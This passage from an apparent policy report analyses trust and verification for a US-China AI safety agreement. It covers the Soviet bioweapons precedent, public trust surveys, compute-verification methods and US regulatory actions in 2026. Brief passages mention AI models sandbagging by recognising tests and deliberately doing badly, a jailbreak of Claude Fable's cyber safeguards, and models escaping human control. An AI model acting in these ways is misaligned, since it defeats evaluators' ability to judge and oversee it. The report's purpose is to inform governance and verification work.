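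Audience costs also protect a promise only if the audience wants the leader to keep it. A president who broke a testing agreement with China to stay ahead might well become more popular. Voters may not even notice a breach, because a rule about evaluating models is more obscure than a threat of war.

Democracies do leave agreements. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and from the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, when international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was meeting its commitments. It has joined the Paris climate agreement twice and left it twice. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, in 2012. Elections give new leaders a reason and a mandate to undo what their predecessors signed, which counts against Lipson's point about continuity.

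But most of these departures were lawful, and all were public. The United States gave Russia the six months' notice that the missile treaty required. Open withdrawal does less harm than secret cheating because the partner can respond. In the game, both states would then race and receive 1, whereas a cheated state would receive 0 or −5. But with frontier models only months apart, six months could be too short for the partner to respond.

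Differences between political systems also affect how much trust an agreement requires. Jervis notes that a state loses more from being exploited when the state exploiting it has very different values. The United States could therefore reasonably require more confidence in China than in Britain before agreeing to a rule, even if it thought both equally likely to keep it. China has the same reason to require more confidence in the United States.

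A country's type of political system is therefore weak evidence, by itself, of whether its government will keep to a safety standard. It matters more whether anyone inside the country could discover a breach and hold the leadership accountable, which varies between issues and between agencies of the same government.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention is the most serious known breach of an arms treaty, and it shows how long a state can cheat when nobody inspects. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but has no system of inspections. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

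The United States could accept such a treaty with little trust because it did not expect to lose much if another country cheated. President Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in 1969, before there was any agreement, and his administration considered them of limited military use to a country with nuclear weapons.

The Soviet government signed the convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it founded Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical research organisation. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that it employed tens of thousands of people and developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. He also wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured former weapons sites in the United States in 1991. That belief makes breaking the rule look like self-defence,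 but it hardly explains the size of the Soviet programme.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons, found that explanation plausible during the 1980s. He could investigate in the city only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), Meselson and his colleagues reported that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

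Western governments had suspected a weapons programme since the outbreak, but they learned its scale only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts had removed much of the evidence and denied everything, but the visitors left convinced they had seen an illegal programme. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

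For most of two decades, then, outsiders could not prove a violation, and this lack of proof told them very little. Suppose a government begins with 60% trust in a rival, and a violation would have only a 10% chance of coming to light. If nothing comes to light, trust should rise to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 62.5%.

If inspectors would have an 80% chance of detecting a violation and they find nothing, trust should rise to

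0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 88%.

Only the second result passes the 86% threshold for the game in which a player who is cheated loses 5. A clean record deserves credit in proportion to the chance that somebody would have caught a breach.

One notorious case can't show how often states break promises that nobody inspects, and most members of the convention have never been credibly accused of running a weapons programme. Democracies aren't always open about such work either. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small plant that could have produced germs and a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials called the work defensive, but some experts thought it approached or crossed the convention's limits. The projects were far smaller than Biopreparat, and reporters exposed them within a few years.

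The comparison with AI is close in one respect, because a data centre that trains a permitted model looks like one that trains a forbidden model, just as a vaccine laboratory can look much like a weapons laboratory. Sverdlovsk was also the kind of accident that safety standards are meant to prevent. The Soviet government hid it because an honest explanation would have exposed the weapons programme. A state that secretly breaks a safety rule has the same reason to hide any resulting accident.

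### Whom people trust

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a Pew Research Center report, is the largest international survey of trust in AI regulators. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and asked the trust questions of another 3,605 in the United States. It asked whether they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. The table shows the share who had some or a lot of trust in each.

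| People surveyed | Own country | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 25 countries | 55% | 53% | 37% | 27% |
| United Kingdom | 57% | 56% | 37% | 24% |
| United States | 44% | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% |

Trust varied widely between countries around these medians. Nigerians trusted each of the three foreign powers more than their own country, and they trusted the United States and China equally. In Indonesia and South Africa, more people trusted China than the United States. Pew did not survey people in China or Russia. It also did not ask anyone abroad about British or Russian regulation, so the 57% for Britain measures only British people's trust in their own country.

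Newer surveys are narrower. The London consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in 2026. Majorities in 11 of them thought China had overtaken the United States in AI, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. Respondents trusted AI models from their own country most, followed by Japan's and then, just behind, America's. Chinese models attracted both strong trust and strong distrust. Most people who said they distrusted American models were using one anyway. GZERO Media's (2026) list of the countries polled includes Britain but neither China nor Russia. These questions also concerned trust in models, which is different from trust in governments.

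*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Baobao Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They had high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, and low trust in national militaries, Facebook and Chinese technology companies. The survey took place before any of the four governments had an institute for testing frontier models, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

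Even for one country, the numbers depend heavily on the question. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 31% of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in the survey it uses. The average was 54%, and the highest was Singapore's 81%. The polling company Ipsos collected those answers in March and April 2025. In the same period, Pew found that 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively. The two surveys covered the same American regulation but differed in their wording and samples.

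Public trust would be evidence of trustworthiness if people mainly trusted governments that keep their rules. The surveys suggest that trust also depends heavily on people's general opinion of a country and on their age. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, against 12% of those with an unfavourable view. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* found that 54% of Spanish adults under 35 trusted China, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over, although both groups were judging the same government.

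Party loyalty also seems to affect trust. In 2024, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the American government to regulate AI. By February 2026, under President Trump, the figures were 61% and 74%, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Policy had also changed, and some people may have been reacting to that. But if they had all judged the same policy by the same standard, the two parties would have moved in the same direction.

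Some public trust may have a sound basis. People may know, for example, that the European Union has passed a detailed law on AI. Surveys can also help predict whether a country would accept a standard written abroad. But most respondents cannot know whether a government tests models properly or hides its accidents. Even Meselson, who knew far more about his subject than survey respondents know about AI regulation, misjudged the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk until he could see the evidence himself.

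### Six questions for each government

A better estimate of trust has to consider what a government can do and has done, as well as its intentions, because a rule can fail at several points. Suppose a government has a 90% chance of recognising a dangerous model, an 80% chance of making the developer stop, and an 80% chance of still having the rule when it is needed. If these chances are independent, the rule works only 58% of the time, even if everyone involved is sincere. That is enough if the loss from being cheated is small, but far too low if the loss is 5.

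The same six questions apply to the United States, China, the United Kingdom and Russia:

1. Can it test models well? A government needs skilled staff, enough access to models and tests that developers haven't trained on. The best sign is that another institute gets similar results with different tests, as AISI and CAISI did for GLM-5.2.

2. Can it compel developers? Voluntary commitments last as long as companies find them convenient. A law that lets officials stop a release is stronger evidence, and an occasion when they used it against an important national company is stronger still.

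3. Does it disclose failures? Any country with a large AI industry will have some, so a government that never reports one is probably hiding something or not looking. Comparisons need care here, because journalists and courts expose more in an open country, which can make its record look worse than that of a country where nobody may ask.

4. Do its rules survive a change of leader or policy? Jervis observes that leaders cannot bind their successors. A rule that one person can cancel by decree is fragile even if that person stays in power, since a leader can have a change of mind.

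5. Does it keep safety apart from commercial and strategic advantage? A testing institute whose government also wants to sell the country's models abroad has a reason to find foreign ones more dangerous. One sign of independence is a published result that embarrasses a domestic company.

6. Has it kept comparable promises? A comparable promise is one that was costly to keep and difficult for others to check. Keeping a trade agreement that benefits both sides every day says little about whether a government would hold back a model that could put it ahead.

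## How compliance could be checked between rivals

Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody may train or release a model above a certain size without first running specified safety tests. Each government would want to check that developers in the other country complied. The incident channel that the two governments agreed in September to set up would not allow such checks, because it carries only what each side chooses to report.

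### What there is to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides verification into four questions: whether a developer's declarations about its training runs are true, whether the declared models meet the agreed requirements, whether the declared data centres also do undeclared work, and whether any data centres are missing from the list. A state that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever of these its rival was worst at checking, so the system is only about as reliable as its weakest part.

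Missiles are easier to check than AI because each one is a physical object that counts towards a limit. Warships were easier still. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study from Oxford, notes that the naval agreements of the early twentieth century needed no inspections, since no state could hide a fleet under construction. AI chips are not themselves forbidden, and the same chips can train a forbidden model one week and forecast the weather the next. Developers can also split a training run between several sites. Verification plans still concentrate on chips because the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, fit on a disk.

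The size limit would probably refer to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare four proposed agreements, which would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If training achieves 40% of that, it takes this long:

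| H100 chips | Power | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

### Finding the data centres

A state can use satellites to look for a rival's data centres without the rival's consent. Analysts look mainly for cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. An image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, though four is a small number and intelligence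 agencies may do better. Satellite images cannot show what a data centre is computing.

Electricity records can help identify data centres, which draw nearly constant power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. However, smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do the same, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines. A verifier would also need the utility's cooperation, and a site powered by its own generators would not appear in the records.

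A chip register would list the location and owner of every AI chip from the factory until its destruction. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it technically feasible to track new chips today because very few companies can make them, though they leave aside the legal and political obstacles. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the necessary lithography machines. Inspectors would need to check only a small sample of the registered chips. If a state had moved 1% of them to a secret site, a check of 300 chosen at random would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one missing.

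Chips sold before the register began are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but the large data centres it has identified hold only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

### Recording what the chips compute

At a declared data centre, the verifier needs evidence of what the chips are doing, and some of it can come from the chips' own security features. With secure boot, a chip runs only approved system software, which can sign a certificate identifying the code and data used in each job. Manufacturers could also make chips that slow down unless they regularly receive a new licence, which would soon make an undeclared data centre useless.

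This would give the most complete record, but Baker and colleagues doubt that the features in current chips would withstand attack by a determined state. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken similar features in leading companies' products, and manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw in a finished chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Harack and colleagues expect redesigned chips to take several years to make up a meaningful share of the total.

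Separate devices could work with existing chips. Network taps would record a sample of the data that chips exchange, and sensors would measure power use. The verifier could then rerun randomly chosen parts of the declared training to see whether they produced the declared results, and check whether the declared work accounted for all the power used. A precise check might require a device for every chip, or millions of devices. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but would make a small violation easier to hide.

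Power readings may be enough to detect AI training even when an operator tries to disguise it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) presents a test that examines readings in five-minute windows. At a facility that is not training a model, it gives false alarms in about 1% of windows, or roughly three times a day. Even the best-disguised training runs trigger it several times as often. A disguised run that triggered it in 4% of windows would produce 11 or 12 alarms a day, and the difference would become clearer the longer the run lasted. Most of the disguises do not work, and the rest make training slower or less efficient. But the test cannot distinguish permitted training runs from prohibited ones, and it needs power readings from a facility that the verifier already knows about.

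Harack and colleagues think governments could design, build and install separate devices after perhaps as little as several months of focused effort. Baker and colleagues, who are more cautious, expect that states could get around both the devices and the chips' own features until research has made substantial progress. They also point out that the most thorough network taps would require new designs for the hardware around the chips. The estimate of several months covers only the devices, so the two studies are closer than they first appear. Harack and colleagues say that rules on computing in data centres are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. That effort had hardly begun when they wrote. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in research grants in 2024 for one family of devices, and a further $2 million to $10 million expected for work on hardware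 mechanisms.

### Inspectors and employees

Inspectors would count chips, look for hidden rooms and check that nobody had tampered with the devices. The International Atomic Energy Agency does comparable work at nuclear sites, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines its methods one by one for lessons that AI verifiers could use. Inspectors cannot search a whole country, so they need another source of information about where undeclared sites might be. If a state then refuses to let them in, the agreement can treat the refusal as a violation.

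A tip about a violation might come from one of the many people who work on a large model. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, not counting many of the people who build and maintain the data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers meet regularly with employees and ask only agreed questions. If every employee attends these meetings, attendance does not identify a whistleblower. They also suggest anonymous reporting and financial rewards.

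If 300 people know about a violation and each independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 78%. With 30 people, it is 14%. But a state can choose loyal people and watch them closely. The Soviet Union kept the scale of its biological weapons programme secret for well over a decade, even though the programme employed tens of thousands of people. AI may also take over much of the research, leaving fewer people who could report a violation.

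Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work need no new technology and could be used soonest. Baker and colleagues count them as three of their six layers of verification, and say each could in principle check the whole agreement. Harack and colleagues consider people too unreliable for an agreement to depend on them alone.

### Tests that reveal only a result

A rival would want to run its own tests to find out whether a model is safe enough, but the developer would not want to hand over the model. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the two states build and guard together.

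While the developer trains or runs the model, equipment in its own data centre produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters calculated from the model and other data. The string does not reveal the data, but any change to the data would produce a different string. The developer later sends the encrypted model to the neutral data centre, where a computer checks that the model matches the string, so the developer cannot substitute a safer model for the test. The rival supplies test questions that the developer never sees, and only the result leaves the building, perhaps just "pass" or "fail".

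According to Baker and colleagues, AISI has tried part of this idea in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. The pilot used confidential computing, a chip feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without showing it to each other. But AISI and Anthropic are not adversaries, and Harack and colleagues still list the neutral data centre as a subject for research. Even if such a centre worked perfectly, a model might recognise the test and deliberately do badly at dangerous tasks.

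### Military secrets, spying and smaller clusters

Armed forces and intelligence agencies will not want foreign inspectors at their sites, but exempting those sites would give a state an obvious place to train a forbidden model. Harack and colleagues think commitments and the neutral data centre could solve much of this problem, because no foreign official has to see the data. They advise governments to keep AI data centres away from other secret equipment. They also want researchers to study whether inspectors could verify data centres built in containers before the military moves them to secret locations. They are much less optimistic about rules for AI in weapons, which they think would be only partly verifiable even after five years of work.

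A rival could also use verification as cover for spying. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the American think tank IAPS, warns that attackers can work out secrets such as encryption keys from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, and that AI hardware is probably poorly protected against this. A verifier's sensors would measure some of the same signals. Baker and colleagues propose simple devices with published designs. Both sides would examine the devices and take some apart at random, and the inspected state would limit what data they could send out. A list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were. States might be less suspicious of a neutral organisation, though it would lack a major power's intelligence services.

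The hardest objection to answer is that better chips and algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous model. If that number fell by two thirds every year, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. Satellites would then be of little use. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably can't keep a given capability out of reach forever. They want verification to give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

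Limits on chip production or on large experiments with new algorithms could provide more time. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research. Limits on research would probably be harder to verify than limits on large training runs, since an algorithm leaves fewer physical traces than a data centre.

### A model trained at an undeclared site

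In a hypothetical case, a state signs an agreement requiring tests for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it has 100,000 undeclared H100 chips. It spends a year turning an old factory with its own power station into a data centre, then trains a model for 29 days. This sequence of events gives a rough idea of how soon anyone would notice, though Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate it.

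| Method | Would it reveal the site? | When? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Probably, unless the state disguises the cooling equipment | During the year of construction |
| Electricity records | No, because the site generates its own power | Never |
| Chip register | Only if the chips came from registered stock | At the next inspection of that stock |
| Devices and joint tests | No, because the state keeps the site and the model out of the system | Never |
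| Inspectors | Only after a tip | Within days or weeks, if the state lets them in |
| Employees and spies | Possibly | From the start of construction, or years later |

The devices and joint tests are the most ambitious parts of the system. They would make cheating at a declared data centre risky, so a state that wanted to cheat would have to build a secret one, which the devices and tests would not reveal.

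The rival has the best chance of detecting the project during construction, because training takes only a month. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 chips would be difficult to hide, but they cannot rule it out. With 10,000 chips, the state would need a much smaller building, but training would take 290 days, which would give employees and spies more time to expose the project. The state could also put the chips under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says it is unclear whether this could work at the necessary scale. The state might also have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such projects, whose employees could reveal it too.

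Suppose that, before training ends, satellites have a 50% chance of revealing the site, employees 40% and spies 40%. If these chances are independent, the rival has an 82% chance of finding out in time (1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6). But careful secrecy would hamper all three methods. If it reduced the chances to 20%, 15% and 15%, the rival's overall chance would be only 42%. These figures are guesses, but they illustrate how much detection depends on how hard a state tries to hide the site.

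### How early detection reduces the trust needed

In the trust game, a state that would lose 5 by being cheated needed 86% trust in its rival. Early detection reduces the expected loss because the state can respond before the rival finishes its model. If being cheated costs *L* on average, keeping to the standard is the better choice when

*t* ≥ (1 + *L*)/(2 + *L*).

Suppose the state loses 5 if it discovers cheating too late and nothing if it discovers it in time. With an 82% chance of discovering it in time, *L* is 0.9 and the trust needed falls to 66%. With a 42% chance, *L* is 2.9 and the state needs 80%. Even if detection were certain, the state would still need 50%, because being cheated would leave it with 0, whereas racing from the start would have given it 1.

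Detecting a possible violation helps a state only if it can act on what it finds. A satellite image of chillers on an unregistered building is grounds for suspicion, but the building might be a cold store. Baker and colleagues recommend a gradual response to ambiguous evidence, starting with a request for an explanation and moving on to investigations, stricter checks, temporary shutdowns and partial penalties. Even if a rival discovered the site on the day training began, a month of correspondence would give the state training the model enough time to finish. An agreement would therefore need to give inspectors access within days of a request.

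## The record of the United States

An agreement on AI safety would have to bind the companies that make the strongest models, and those companies are American. The US government has shown that it can test their models well and force one off the market within hours. But no federal law sets out what a developer must do before releasing a model, so most federal work on AI safety depends on voluntary agreements and on orders that a president can cancel.

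### A testing agency without a director

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government about very large training runs and to share the results of their safety tests. His administration founded the US AI Safety Institute soon afterwards. Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute CAISI and also told it to oppose foreign regulation that burdened American technology. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

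Testing continued after these changes. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI evaluates models before release under voluntary agreements with major developers, mainly for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. NIST announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 6 May 2026 but later removed the announcement, CIO Dive reports.

CAISI's work seems to be of high quality. CAISI and Britain's AISI reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2 using different tests. In 2025, CAISI's staff found a flaw that could let an attacker take control of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI then fixed and disclosed it.

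The agency is small, however, and its leadership is unstable. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST has since run the agency as acting director. The agency has also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August.

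In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry, while others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president might bring the agency more influence and money. A House committee advanced a bill in June that would write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The law would make the agency harder to abolish, but committee approval is only an early step towards passing it.

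Some of the most sensitive testing may go to the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026, Trump told several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The NSA has far more money and experience in this field than CAISI. But another government could learn little from classified results, and it would have reason to distrust a tester that also breaks into foreign computers.

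### What developers have to do

Under the June order, developers can choose whether to give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using this scheme to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) notes that any regulation would have to come from Congress.

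On 29 September 2026, after the agent incidents of the summer, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its terms at length. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. These must also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
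2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also promise to meet to develop common standards, and they accept that turning the four steps into law "may make sense" later.

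The accord has no legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also has no common auditor or test method. None of its four layers commits a company to stop at a particular level of danger, and by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

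Still, the accord calls for controls that a cautious regulator would want, including outside auditors and a board committee that cannot easily claim ignorance. The leading American developers all signed, so none of them has to pay for these controls while its main competitors save the money. A company that falsely advertised its compliance might also break existing law against deceptive business practices. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026), written before the accord, accepts voluntary rules as a temporary measure but warns that if governments treat them as permanent, the result will be "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability".

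Binding safety duties come from the states. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois's SB 315 also imposes duties on developers. Trump cannot repeal these laws by executive order, and a company that wants customers nationwide cannot easily avoid them. But the fines are small for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and neither California nor New York requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

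The Trump administration wants to remove many state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, 2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws, but Congress had not done so by June, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*. The administration argues that developers need one national rule instead of fifty. That is a reasonable argument for a federal safety law, but a weaker one for removing state duties before such a law exists.

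Congress may now write a federal AI safety law. In November 2026 the Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and they take control in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes a planned rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would override only less strict state laws. It would require more incident reporting, and disclosure and audits when developers use AI to help build new models. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 senators and about 290 members of the House.

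### Safety and advantage in one plan

The AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration's general strategy, is mainly a plan for winning the AI race. It calls for building data centres faster, reducing regulation and exporting complete American AI systems to allies. It also recommends that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend AI funds.

The plan recommends safety measures, including government testing for national-security risks and research into interpretability and the control of AI systems. But it also directs CAISI to study Chinese models for signs of censorship and Communist Party propaganda. Foreign buyers have good reason to want that information, but CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American exports.

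### The suspension of Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump's order had ruled out mandatory approval under the new scheme, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop every foreign national from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban included foreign nationals living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic disabled both models for all users that evening. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of American export controls of this kind.

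Both models had the same underlying abilities, but Fable had safeguards to keep ordinary users from using the most dangerous cyber skills. The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the model, making it ignore those safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the company had received only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no such controls, could do similar work.

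Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. But it said the letter gave no details of the government's concern, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the danger justified the order.

The government has a reasonable case, because officials who suspect that attackers can reach a powerful cyber tool cannot always wait until they are sure. Anthropic had itself called an earlier Mythos model too dangerous for general release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who remarked that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

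Others suspected a political motive. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, said he could not tell whether the suspension was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. He found it absurd that the administration would sell advanced chips to China while keeping the best models from the British. The AI critic Gary Marcus warned that the order might drive Chinese-born researchers back to China.

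*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This counts against the explanation that the government had a personal vendetta against Anthropic, although Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

The government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, then lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Lutnick said the two weeks of work with Anthropic had ensured "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, though such testing looks less voluntary when a developer knows the government can restrict its products. The company also said it would work with Amazon,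 Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how severe jailbreaks are.

The episode is strong evidence that Washington can compel a leading American company, but weaker evidence that it would enforce a safety standard, because the order depended on who the users were. An American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, and a model that escaped human control would be just as dangerous if only Americans had been using it. Washington's request that developers withhold models from British testers similarly treats foreigners differently from Americans. Anthropic says it wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Such a process would also help other countries predict how the United States will act.

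### The chip rule of November 2026

Before 16 November 2026, American export controls restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent the same chips in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department then issued a rule to close this gap. The department wanted to ensure that its restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

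A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Russia or about 20 other countries. The limit is 12 million points of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it works on. About 750 Nvidia H100s reach this limit. At the training speed assumed earlier for verification, they would take over ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so the limit covers any cluster that could train a frontier model.

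The rule applies to chips already installed abroad as well as new ones, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of smuggling. The department will decide on applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

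Lawyers have questioned whether the department has this power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that officials used to say export rules did not cover computing as a service, and had asked Congress to extend them. The firm also sees signs of a split within the government, because the department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The rule also affects allies, and chip designers in Israel face immediate disruption unless they already have American approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

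The other objection is that US policy is inconsistent. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia, the administration agreed to let the company sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. Tencent's approval alone was for 200 times the roughly 750 chips at which the new rule begins to require a licence. None of the approved chips had shipped by that date, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China. Even so, it is hard to justify both policies with a single view of the danger from Chinese AI.

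The rule could still help safety indirectly by lengthening the American lead, though nothing requires companies to use that lead to take precautions. Data centres must also find out who owns the companies that rent their chips, and some of those records would be useful for verifying an agreement. But the November rule also removed a Biden administration control on exports of model weights. Congress seems more willing to legislate on chips than on safety. The House leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

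### What comes to light

A great deal of information comes out of the United States, though often not by the government's choice. OpenAI and Anthropic published reports on the agent incidents of 2026, and OpenAI let METR investigate. The published accounts described failures that neither company would have wanted in the news before selling shares to the public.

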